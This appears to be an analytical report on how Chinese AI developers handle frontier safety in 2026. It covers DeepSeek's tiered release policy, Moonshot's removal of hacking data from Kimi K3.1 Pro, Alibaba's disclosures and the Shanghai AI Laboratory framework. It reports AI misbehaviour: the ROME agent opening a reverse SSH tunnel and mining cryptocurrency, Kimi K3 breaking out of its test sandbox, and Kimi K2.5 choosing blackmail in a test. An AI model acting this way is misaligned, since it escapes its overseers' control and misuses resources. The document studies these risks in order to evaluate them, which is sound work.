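- the model's name, version, release date, architecture and size
- how DeepSeek distributes it, and under what licence
- its intended uses and known limits
- the data used in training, including how DeepSeek handled personal information
- a statement that DeepSeek evaluated the model under the policy, with the risk areas covered, a summary of the results and the reasons for the release decision.

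DeepSeek's rule that a flagship model must come with a safety statement is a large change, because the technical report on V4 had no safety section. If the next flagship arrives without a statement, anyone will be able to see that the company has broken its own rule. For an L3 model, however, ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek has not committed to publishing the full analysis of the safety margin. Readers would learn that DeepSeek found the margin sufficient, but perhaps little about why.

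The full policy may include some of the missing details, such as the reference models and tests, the scores that count as "matching" a rival, the definition of the margin, or a voting rule for the committee. It might also cover models that DeepSeek uses internally and never releases. The Seoul commitments allow companies to keep sensitive details private, but a list of reference models would reveal very little.

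Even in summary form, the policy is effectively a safety framework, although it isn't called one. Its thresholds are vague, but several of the Seoul signatories' frameworks are vague too.

### Where the wording comes from

DeepSeek's four risks closely match those in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which companies can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code lists cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. DeepSeek's list omits only the radiological and nuclear risks.

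The definitions provide stronger evidence than the list. Under loss of control, the Code lists misalignment with human values and then seven other sources of risk: self-reasoning, self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to having goals modified, power-seeking, and the autonomous creation or improvement of AI systems. 赵's summary of DeepSeek's definition gives the same seven in the same order. Two groups of writers are very unlikely to have chosen these seven independently, particularly as "self-reasoning" is an odd item to include.

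Other terms in the policy also suggest the Code's influence. "Systemic risk" is the EU's term, whereas American companies more often write about catastrophic or severe risk. The Code also uses safety margins and treats a model's propensities separately from its capabilities. The contents of DeepSeek's model cards resemble the documentation form in the Code's transparency chapter. DeepSeek may have worked from the Code directly or received its language through an adviser.

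DeepSeek's policy follows the European model only in part. METR (2025) hosts a Safety and Security Framework, the kind of document the Code requires, with headings for estimated timelines to higher tiers, reports on the risks of internal use, and readiness for serious incidents. Press accounts of DeepSeek's policy describe nothing equivalent to the first two. DeepSeek promises to follow public reports and research about its models after release and to accept feedback, which is a modest form of incident monitoring.

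That framework also has a heading for "similarly safe or safer models", an idea from the Code, which lets a developer do less work on a model that is no riskier than a suitable reference model. DeepSeek's L1 is similar, but the Code requires the reference model to have passed a full risk assessment, while DeepSeek uses the strongest model available for download. Adding the Code's condition would make it much less likely that one careless release lowers the standard for the next.

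The red lines come from version 2.0 of a Chinese framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to ChinaTechNews. The ethics committee probably follows Chinese rules too. China's 2023 trial measures on ethics review in science and technology use almost the same name for such committees and also require at least seven members.

There is less evidence that DeepSeek borrowed from American companies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has included a comparison with competitors since April 2025. It allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But OpenAI starts from fixed descriptions of dangerous capabilities and treats the comparison as an exception, whereas DeepSeek starts from the comparison. Anthropic's safety levels are numbered, like DeepSeek's tiers, but a model's level depends on its own abilities.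 Numbered tiers and a committee are too common to be evidence of copying. The policy's distinctive phrases come from Brussels and its red lines from Shanghai, which weakens any claim that DeepSeek was imitating its competitors.

### Early reactions

The first reactions came mainly from the technology press. 程 contrasted DeepSeek with OpenAI and Anthropic, which had announced that week that they would slow down to work on safety. DeepSeek had instead chosen to keep publishing weights and to sort the risks before each release. 程 also doubted whether DeepSeek could keep running its tests without filters, quantify a safety margin, or respond in time to warning signs after a release.

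According to ChinaTechNews, users abroad can still run DeepSeek's models on their own machines, but the company may now keep its best models for its hosted service, leaving people who run the models themselves with older or weaker versions. The site added that organisations subject to the EU's AI Act may still have to test downloaded weights themselves, because DeepSeek sets no numerical limits and may not publish its full analysis.

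刘 questioned whether companies in such a competitive industry would keep safety promises that conflicted with their commercial interests. DeepSeek's reputation rests heavily on open weights, so that conflict would be strongest at L3, when the company would finally have a model as good as the best closed ones but its own rules would forbid releasing the weights.

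## Moonshot AI and the limits it set on Kimi's hacking ability

In October 2026, Moonshot AI set a limit on its own open releases, six weeks before DeepSeek did. It stated the limit briefly, in a passage about hacking in the launch post for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot had published no safety evaluation for an earlier model it released that January, so outside researchers had to supply one.

### What outsiders found in Kimi K2.5

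The January model was Kimi K2.5. In *Kimi K2.5*, Willison (2026) described it as an extension of K2, a text-only model with a trillion parameters. Moonshot had added the ability to read images and trained it to divide a job among several agents working at once.

In *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026), outside researchers focused on risks that open weights are likely to make worse and compared the model with two closed ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The tests covered help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, as well as cyberattacks, political censorship, bias, ordinary harmful requests and misaligned behaviour such as sabotage. The model only answered questions in some tests and worked as an agent in others.

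On subjects with both peaceful and harmful uses, K2.5 was about as capable as the two American models, but it refused far fewer requests related to weapons. The researchers concluded that it might help someone build a weapon. Its general cybersecurity skills were competitive, but it did not seem to match the best models at finding and exploiting software flaws on its own. The researchers were also concerned by its ability to sabotage work and its tendency to copy itself, although they saw no sign of long-term malicious goals.

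Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested K2.5 in a fictional scenario where an agent can resort to blackmail. In roughly a quarter of runs the model wrote that it might be in a test. It was about as likely to choose blackmail in those runs as in the others.

On this evidence, weapons were a more urgent problem for Moonshot than hacking. The limit it set nine months later covers only hacking.

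### The British and American tests of K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that the launch caused alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington. With 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 was one of the largest open-weight models ever.

According to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), UK AISI had recently found that the best new open models performed about as well at hacking as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

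On 23 July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They compared K3 with leading American models and with Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model at hacking in June.

One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 real flaws in a component of the Chrome browser and measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each, up to full control of the target. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the scores to one decimal place. The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

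| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws that led to full control, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 was therefore the strongest open-weight model on these tests, though far behind the American leaders. The gap is clearest in the row on full control, where K3's 32.2% consists entirely of partial progress. K3 averaged 17 steps, but TechInformed points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 17 has done less than half the work.

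K3 completed the whole network attack in one attempt out of ten. The two most reliable American models had completed it in six and seven. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

The institutes ran only some of their tests because of the way K3 was hosted. They normally combine many tests into one overall cyber score, on a scale where gaining 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a model's success rate from 50% to about 91%. K3's overall score came from ExploitBench alone, so it has a wider margin of error than the other models' scores, and K3 might do better or worse against software other than a browser. The simulated network was also easier to attack than real systems usually are, because it contained a deliberate route through the system, had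 no defenders, and did not penalise actions that would set off alarms.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the network. The institutes published this finding before Moonshot's planned release date for the weights, so the safeguards were weak even before anyone could remove them.

The American models had safeguards too, but the institutes switched off the external ones to measure the models' full ability, so the scores don't show how much help an ordinary user could get. A criminal might learn more from K3 than from a much stronger model that refuses to answer. According to The Decoder, UK AISI warned that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

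The Decoder also suggested a reason why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other tasks. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced help with cyberattacks, so outputs collected from its models would contain little on the subject. If the accusation is true, Anthropic's safeguards may have limited K3's hacking ability without any decision by Moonshot. This is speculation, and K3's successor soon closed much of the gap.

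The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Moonshot then published the weights with a technical report. In August, during a security firm's test, K3 got out of its sandbox and found the answers online, according to The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026).

Publishing the weights also allowed small groups to examine K3. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested the model for misalignment, honesty, persuasion, resistance to jailbreaks and dangerous knowledge, among other things. It compared K3 on Moonshot's own service, where the filter and the model's reasoning were both on, to a copy hosted elsewhere that had neither. The comparison is realistic because people use K3 in both ways, but it can't isolate the filter's effect because the reasoning setting also changed.

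### What Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. It is K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which a developer refines a model already trained on a huge body of data. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes using reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of work, with the model attempting tasks and getting rewards for success.

The model became better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. Maier reports that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general data it used midway through training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both for the open release but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

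Moonshot then measured the effect with its own benchmark, in which a model must write exploits for recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. A model passes a task if it succeeds within three attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives scores for two other open-weight models.

| Model | Tasks solved on Moonshot's benchmark |
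|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro trained without the removals | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Without the removals, the new model would have scored 57.2 points higher than K3. The removals cut that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. They doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but a model that still solves 81% of them is a capable hacking tool. Maier calls the effect more modest than Moonshot's framing suggests. The effect was probably limited because writing exploits draws on the same skills as other programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

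The removals put the released K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the unreduced version would have beaten. If V4.1-Flash was the best downloadable model at hacking, as DeepSeek believed, the removals would have moved K3.1 Pro from L2 to L1 for cyberattacks under the rules DeepSeek published in December.

However, a single benchmark is a weak basis for such a ranking. V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of Moonshot's tasks, but DeepSeek reports that it scored only 15.3% on ExploitGym. Moonshot's benchmark seems fairly easy for current models, and an easy test can hide large differences between the best ones. The removals might look more or less effective on a harder test.

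The released version's weights are on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, so other groups can run hacking tests on it, but they can't repeat Moonshot's comparison without the version that kept the security data.

The removals, unlike a filter, still have an effect after someone downloads the model, but they are not permanent. People with suitable security data could train some of the ability back in, or start from K3, whose weights were already public. Moonshot's licence is unlikely to stop them. The conditions that TechInformed describes in the K3 licence are commercial, such as a separate agreement for large hosting businesses and branding requirements for the most successful products. K3.1 Pro also has a custom licence, according to its Hugging Face page.

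### How far the limit amounts to a policy

Moonshot explained the removals by citing its general aim of not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", Reuters reported in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). Safety frameworks normally include both limits on what a company will publish and actions that support those limits, such as these removals.

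The threshold is much less clear. "Absolute frontier" seems to mean the best that any model can do, including closed ones. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro meets the standard because it is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. For a launch on 23 October, those would be models available by about 23 July.

This could serve as a measurable rule. Let *c* be the hacking ability of the model Moonshot wants to release, and let *f*(*t*) be that of the best closed model available to the public at time *t*, measured in months. Moonshot could then publish the weights only if

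*c* < *f*(*t* − 3).

Moonshot presented the three-month interval as a fact about K3.1 Pro and did not promise to apply it to later models. A usable rule would also need a named benchmark, a list of closed models and a margin for error. Maier notes that outsiders can't check the comparison with closed models, on which the whole argument depends.

Even as a firm rule, a three-month gap would be lenient, because the open models that UK AISI measured in 2026 were already four to seven months behind. GLM-5.2, for instance, was closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months earlier. The rule would not have restrained GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest open models of early summer.

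Moonshot compares its model with closed ones, whereas DeepSeek's policy requires extra checks once a model matches the best downloadable one. Moonshot could therefore publish weights far more dangerous than any already in circulation without breaking its stated limit. Closed models run behind filters and account checks, as the K3 evaluation illustrated, so a less capable open model can still give attackers something they could not easily get before.

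Like DeepSeek, Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, for instance by letting organisations inspect old software that rarely gets a security review. It also argues that hacking ability should spread gradually. The defensive benefit is real, but attackers get the same weights on the same day. Moonshot's own models did not improve gradually, since their scores rose from 33.3% to 81% in just over three months, although DeepSeek had already released a model that scored higher on the same test.

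The limit leaves out most of what a safety framework would include. It does not cover loss of control or biological and chemical weapons, where the outside evaluation of K2.5 had found the more worrying results. It does not specify a person or committee to decide whether a model is too close to the frontier. Its wording is broad enough to include future models, but it expresses an aim, and Moonshot has not committed to repeating the comparison.

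I would still count it as a framework-like policy, though a very narrow one, because its stated reason for withholding weights applies beyond K3.1 Pro. The test result is more valuable. Maier suggests asking other developers for the same before-and-after comparison, which would show how much their safeguards reduce a dangerous ability.

It is unclear what prompted the limit. China's draft export controls on AI hacking tools are an unlikely cause, because Moonshot announced the limit about a week after China proposed them, and a company can't remove data from a model's training and retrain it in a week. Moonshot may have known the draft was coming, though. The joint evaluation in July was early enough to have influenced the decision. It showed publicly that K3's safeguards were weak, but it included no recommendations for Moonshot. There is also little sign that Moonshot copied American frameworks.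 Unlike OpenAI's fixed thresholds, Moonshot's limit moves whenever a competitor releases a stronger model.

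## Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and StepFun

Most of these companies are far larger than DeepSeek or Moonshot. Alibaba runs shopping sites and a cloud computing business, ByteDance owns TikTok, Tencent owns the messaging service WeChat, and Baidu began as a search engine, while StepFun is the only start-up. As of early December 2026, none of the five is known to have published a safety framework or a similar policy such as DeepSeek's.

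The evidence that a company has not published a safety framework is strongest for Alibaba, because the Future of Life Institute looked for one when it compiled its July index and found none. The institute did not grade the other four companies. SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, covered all five in October, but it counted published test results, not policies. One of the other four could have posted a policy on its Chinese website without attracting much notice.

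### Why Alibaba got a D-

The institute gave Alibaba's cloud division 0.87 out of 4.3, a D-, the same grade as in the previous edition. Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments, received almost the same score.

| Area | Alibaba | Z.ai | Anthropic (highest overall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | D+ |
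| Governance and accountability | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | B+ |
| Overall | D- (0.87) | D- (0.88) | C+ (2.66) |

Neither Alibaba nor Z.ai had published a framework, but both scored above an F in that area, partly because reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams.

Alibaba's F for risk assessment is the easiest grade to check. The institute found no mention of tests of Qwen 3.5 Max, then Alibaba's flagship, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming, or manipulation. It also found no public sign that outsiders had tested the model before release, or that Alibaba paid researchers to report ways around its safeguards.

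Alibaba's disclosures do not give outsiders enough information to tell whether Qwen 3.5 Max would have met a threshold similar to Meta's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Meta, by contrast, reported that its Muse Spark model met that threshold without safeguards, and that safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower", according to the Future of Life Institute.

Other criticisms are less specific to Alibaba. The institute advised it to publish a framework, stop leaving safety strategy to the government, and set up a whistleblower policy. It gave Z.ai and DeepSeek identically worded advice, and remarked that all three companies' ratings mostly reflected Chinese regulation. Chinese law, for example, requires companies to label AI-generated content. On governance, reviewers cited retaliation against an Alibaba employee who had reported a sexual assault, which is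 serious but has little bearing on how the company tests its models.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Reviewers with other views might have graded more generously, but they would still have had no dangerous-capability tests to grade. The grade doesn't cover Qwen4-Max because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

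### How Qwen performs in outside tests

Alibaba received a poor grade for disclosure, but one of its models did well on safety tests. The Future of Life Institute collected results for a preview of Qwen3.6-Max on HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark of five tests that DeepSeek had also used on R1. Qwen averaged 0.98 out of 1, the highest of the eight models with results. GPT-5.5 scored 0.97 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.96.

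HELM Safety mostly covers ordinary harmful requests, and Qwen did much worse on questions closer to severe risk. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, tests whether models refuse expert-level virology questions whose answers could help someone cause harm. Qwen scored 99.5, where lower is better, so it apparently answered nearly all of them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got the same score, GPT-5.5 scored 84 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.3. On another test, which measures how readily a model lies under pressure, Qwen scored 38.5, against 15.8 for Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and 9.9 for GPT-5.5, where lower is again better.

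Alibaba had some good results available, but also a bad one in an area where safety frameworks usually set thresholds. The smaller Qwen models are also a concern because Alibaba publishes their weights without protections that would survive retraining.

According to the index, Alibaba has two layers of safety work, one done by a team that works on the Qwen models themselves and the other by the company's security team. The existence of two teams does not show what they test or whether either can delay a release.

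The index also lists much more impressive safety practices under Alibaba's name, but they probably belong to Z.ai, so they are poor evidence about Alibaba. They include emergency drills, a 24-hour duty roster, and the ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours. The list comes from answers to the institute's company survey, which Z.ai returned and Alibaba did not. Elsewhere, the institute praises Z.ai's incident response.

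### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

Alibaba's most useful safety disclosure concerns ROME, an experimental agent with 30 billion parameters. During reinforcement learning, the agent began to probe Alibaba's internal networks without instructions to do so. It then opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside a protected network that lets an outside computer in, and diverted some of the training hardware to mining cryptocurrency.

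In a paper about its system for training agents, Alibaba described an incident in which a firewall caught an agent before the researchers noticed anything. The firewall reported a burst of security violations, and the suspicious outgoing traffic repeatedly coincided with particular training episodes. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers thought Alibaba had "properly addressed" the problem and credited it with being more open than its peers about misaligned behaviour.

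That credit seems fair, because the paper is dated 2025 and so Alibaba described an agent attacking its surroundings before DeepSeek did. But ROME is about one-eightieth the size of Alibaba's flagship, Qwen4-Max, and the incident is not direct evidence of how the flagship behaves. It also exposed a weakness in Alibaba's monitoring, since a general security tool found what the people running the training had missed. Alibaba has published no rule on when such behaviour should halt a training run.

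### ByteDance's new department

TechNode reports that ByteDance reorganised its safety work in August 2026 by forming a top-level department for AI data and safety, with the same rank as Seed (its model research division) and Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok). Wang Yinglei, who previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok, leads the department.

The department grew out of a global data team that ByteDance set up in 2023, and most of its reported work is still on data. It finds and cleans training data, generates synthetic data, sets standards, and checks quality for ByteDance's models. Some of this work can improve safety, because developers can remove dangerous material from the data before training, as DeepSeek says it does. But none of the reported tasks involves testing whether a finished model could help with a cyberattack or escape control, and the department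 is not known to have published anything on safety.

The ByteDance department's rank may matter later, because a department that reports at the same level as the model developers is better placed to object to a release than a team inside their division. But ByteDance would have to give the department the power to object, and there is no public evidence that the company has done so.

Even less is known about Tencent, Baidu and StepFun. AI Imperative 2030's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed thirty companies, without naming these three, and found that 60% of the American companies published detailed information on novel risks involving their products or users, while none of the Chinese companies did. The project presents Chinese AI as a military rival, and its result depends on a narrow definition of risk reporting. DeepSeek had published its long safety report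 on R1 three months before the review.

### The SemiAnalysis count

SemiAnalysis made the most systematic attempt to measure safety disclosure. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. Z.ai and MiniMax signed the Seoul commitments, so the total includes more than non-signatories.

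In *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, Antipov (2026) counted a release as having a safety result if the developer had published a specific test outcome for that version of the model. The outcome could concern harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities.

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Safety result after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
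| Safety result, timing not reported | 6 | 0.7% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |
| Remainder | 13 | 1.5% |

The third and last rows are calculated by subtraction. For six of the 31 releases with a result, it is unclear from press accounts whether the result came before or after launch. The remaining 13 releases presumably came with some safety information, but no test result that SemiAnalysis could match to a particular model.

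For the 16 late results, the median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349. Such delays matter most for open weights, because the developer can't recall them if the results are bad.

Antipov reports that only four of the nine results available at launch dealt with how the model behaved, and only three covered its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological harm. A developer could therefore appear in the top row of the table without testing for any of the risks a safety framework mainly addresses.

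Antipov's count of developers' own disclosures can't support the article's headline claim that China threw out its safety rules to beat Silicon Valley. Antipov acknowledges that companies may have run tests without publishing them, as DeepSeek probably did with V4. The count may also miss results that someone else publishes. For example, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited companies to submit models for safety assessments in June and July 2026. It planned to issue certificates and publicise the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

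The larger problem is the denominator, which counts an average of 95 releases from each of nine companies. Few of those can have been frontier models. Developers often publish one model in several sizes, and a small version may pose little severe risk. The count also goes back to 2021, when few developers anywhere reported safety results for each model. OpenAI published its GPT-4 System Card in 2023.

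If only 100 of the 857 releases were important models, and all 31 safety results belonged to them, the disclosure rate would be 31% instead of 3.6%. Even then, the rate at launch would be only 9%. The low overall figure may therefore exaggerate the problem, but the finding that developers seldom publish results by launch is fairly secure.

### Leading models of 2026

The press accounts give no separate figure for the share of leading 2026 models with published safety results. The closest figure is for reasoning models, most of which are recent, though many are small. Antipov reports that 93% of reasoning models had no published safety results. The remaining 7% is about twice the rate for all releases.

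Looking at individual flagships gives a different picture.

| Model | What its developer published about dangerous abilities |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | No safety evaluation |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | A hacking score, but no risk assessment |
| DeepSeek-V4 | No safety section |
| Qwen 3.5 Max (Alibaba) | No tests in any of the five areas that the index covers |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | The nearest thing to a cyber or biological risk assessment in the SemiAnalysis count |
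| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Three hacking scores and an account of misbehaviour in training |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Hacking scores with and without security training data |

The first four models, released in the first half of the year, came without a real test of severe risk, while the three released later all came with at least something relevant. The sample is small and uneven. It excludes Kimi K3 and every model from ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and StepFun, and DeepSeek presented its hacking scores as achievements. Still, disclosure at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai seems to have improved during 2026. The SemiAnalysis count covers only part of this improvement because it ended before Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek published its policy.

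### Start-ups and large companies

All three of those developers are younger and smaller than Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu. This may be surprising, since a large company can more easily afford a safety team and already has lawyers and policy staff to write a framework.

Open weights may explain part of the difference. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of their best models, so outsiders can test them with the filters removed and will probably find any serious weakness. The developers therefore gain little by withholding bad results. Alibaba has kept the weights of its recent flagship models private, which makes it harder for outsiders to replicate its testing and easier for Alibaba to keep the results secret.

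Foreign attention has probably mattered too. The American and British governments tested models from DeepSeek or Moonshot and published unflattering results, which gave both companies a reason to show that they were dealing with the risks. Large companies may also have more to lose from publishing safety results. A poor hacking result could worry the businesses that buy Alibaba's cloud services, while a start-up that depends on its reputation among researchers may gain from publishing one.

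These explanations are plausible but hard to separate, and the Seoul commitments complicate them. Of the five start-ups in the SemiAnalysis count, Z.ai and MiniMax signed, while none of the four large companies did. A higher rate among start-ups could partly reflect that promise to two governments. Signing can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek and Moonshot never signed and have published more about severe risks than Alibaba has. Being a start-up doesn't seem to be enough either, since StepFun, which also didn't sign, has no known safety policy.

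## The Shanghai AI Laboratory framework

The earliest full safety framework from a developer outside the Seoul list came from a research institute, not from any of these companies. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, more than 16 months before DeepSeek's policy. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter issue on that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai, calls it China's first comprehensive framework for severe risks from general-purpose models. Concordia AI was describing its own work, but there was little competition for the title. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a commentary on China's AI safety institutions, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. (The similarly named *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026)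 from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, is a different document.)

The framework grew out of an idea that the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, presented at the same conference in 2024. Zhou's "45-degree law" holds that AI safety should advance in proportion to capability, like a 45-degree line on a graph of the two. Zhou also suggested yellow lines as warnings and red lines as limits.

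### Risk classes, threats and lines

The process has six stages. A developer identifies the risks, sets thresholds, analyses the model, evaluates the results against the thresholds, reduces the risks that remain, and assigns responsibility for the whole process.

AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* sorts risks into four classes by source, according to the laboratory's web page for the project. Misuse comes from malicious outsiders, and loss of control comes from a model's own tendency to undermine human control. Accidents come from human error or a model's misjudgement in critical infrastructure. Systemic risks arise when widespread use of AI clashes with existing economic and social institutions. The source of a risk determines which safeguards can work. For example, checking customers' identities may stop a criminal but not a model that resists shutdown.

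For each threat, the developer examines three things, which the laboratory calls E-T-C:

- the deployment environment, meaning where the model runs, who uses it and what oversight exists
- the threat source, meaning the person, fault or tendency that would set off the harm
- the enabling capability, meaning the abilities that make the harm possible.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a later companion for models with downloadable weights, gives particular attention to "bottleneck" capabilities. These are the abilities that most directly determine whether someone can cause a given harm.

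The E-T-C analysis produces the two lines. A red line is an outcome that nobody should accept. A yellow line is a concrete scenario that could lead to that outcome and serves as an early warning. The lines divide models into three zones, each with its own response. The table compares the responses in the laboratory's first evaluation report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), with those that Tse and colleagues recommend for open weights.

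| Zone | Response in the 2025 report | Response for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring | Full release, provided that modified copies would also be acceptably safe |
| Yellow | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment | Staged release, access for vetted users, or a hosted service while the developer evaluates a release |
| Red | Suspension of development, deployment or both until the developer has reduced the risk | Suspension of release until a new evaluation |

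These lines do not change when a competitor releases a stronger model, unlike DeepSeek's tiers and Moonshot's limit on hacking ability. The red zone also covers development, while press accounts do not make clear whether DeepSeek's policy does.

The framework's weak point is that it defines red lines by outcomes, such as a disabled power grid, that could happen only after release. Evaluators can measure what a model does in a sandbox, but they then have to judge whether a test score makes such an outcome likely enough to cross the line, and two competent teams could disagree.

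### Cyber offence from threat to response

Hacking is the easiest area to follow through all the stages. In the February update to the laboratory's evaluation report, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe two ways a model could add to the danger, a distinction they credit to Google. In "uplift", a person carries out the attack and the model supplies skills the person lacks. In "autonomy", the model carries out the whole attack, from reconnaissance to the final objective.

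Suppose a criminal group with modest skills wants to lock hospitals out of their records and demand a ransom. The group is the threat source. The deployment environment is a hosted model with command-line access and very little monitoring. The bottleneck capability is probably persistence, because the group has no expert to step in when an attack goes wrong. The red line might be an attack that shuts down many hospitals at once. The yellow line would be a realistic scenario that could lead to such an attack, such as a model breaking into one ordinary hospital network without expert help.

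The laboratory tests uplift with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must get into a server and find a hidden piece of text. Each challenge isolates a skill an attacker would need, such as breaking encryption. The laboratory tests autonomy with PACEbench, which measures whether a model can carry out attacks in realistic environments. Liu and colleagues added 17 complex scenarios to PACEbench, which now has 32 environments.

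A model that solves many of the challenges but gets stuck partway through the complete attacks might stay in the green zone. If it completed them reliably, the developer would have to treat it as yellow. According to Tse and colleagues, the current version of the framework relies on three safeguards for yellow-zone models: identity checks for users, restrictions on the hosted model's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where and how people deploy it. The developer would suspend the model if it concluded that the model had crossed the red line.

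All three yellow-zone measures fail once the weights are public. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend a lower threshold for open weights. They also want developers to assess what a well-resourced group could make the model do by retraining it, instead of how the released version behaves. In the example, the criminals wouldn't need to retrain the model themselves, because a more skilled group could remove the safeguards and post the altered model for download.

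In July 2025 the laboratory found that no model had crossed the yellow line for cyber offence. Seven months later, Liu and colleagues reported that models solved easy and moderate challenges quickly but consistently failed those that required long planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code). When a first attempt failed, the models typically couldn't correct it.

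By July 2026, Kimi K3 and two American models had exceeded that ceiling and completed the British institute's long simulated network attack. Results can differ between tests, but evaluating models once or twice a year is clearly too slow for this area.

### What the laboratory's tests found

For the first report, the laboratory tested 18 models available by 10 July 2025. Eight came from developers outside the Seoul list: six from Alibaba and two from DeepSeek. The other ten came from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Liu and colleagues tested 13 newer models and revisited five of the seven areas.

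| Area | Result in July 2025 | What the February 2026 update added |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model crossed the yellow line | Harder attack scenarios |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow zone possible for most models | No new tests |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models in the yellow zone | Stronger persuasion by newer reasoning models |
| Deception and scheming | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow | Dishonesty after training on data with only 1–5% flawed examples |
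| Uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line | Agents that pick up unsafe habits through their memories and tools |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow | A test in which the model faces repeated threats of termination |
| Collusion between agents | No zone assigned | No new tests |

No model crossed a red line in 2025, but models crossed yellow lines in three areas and may have done so in a fourth. Collusion has no zone because the laboratory considers it a systemic risk, which an evaluator can't judge from a single model's abilities.

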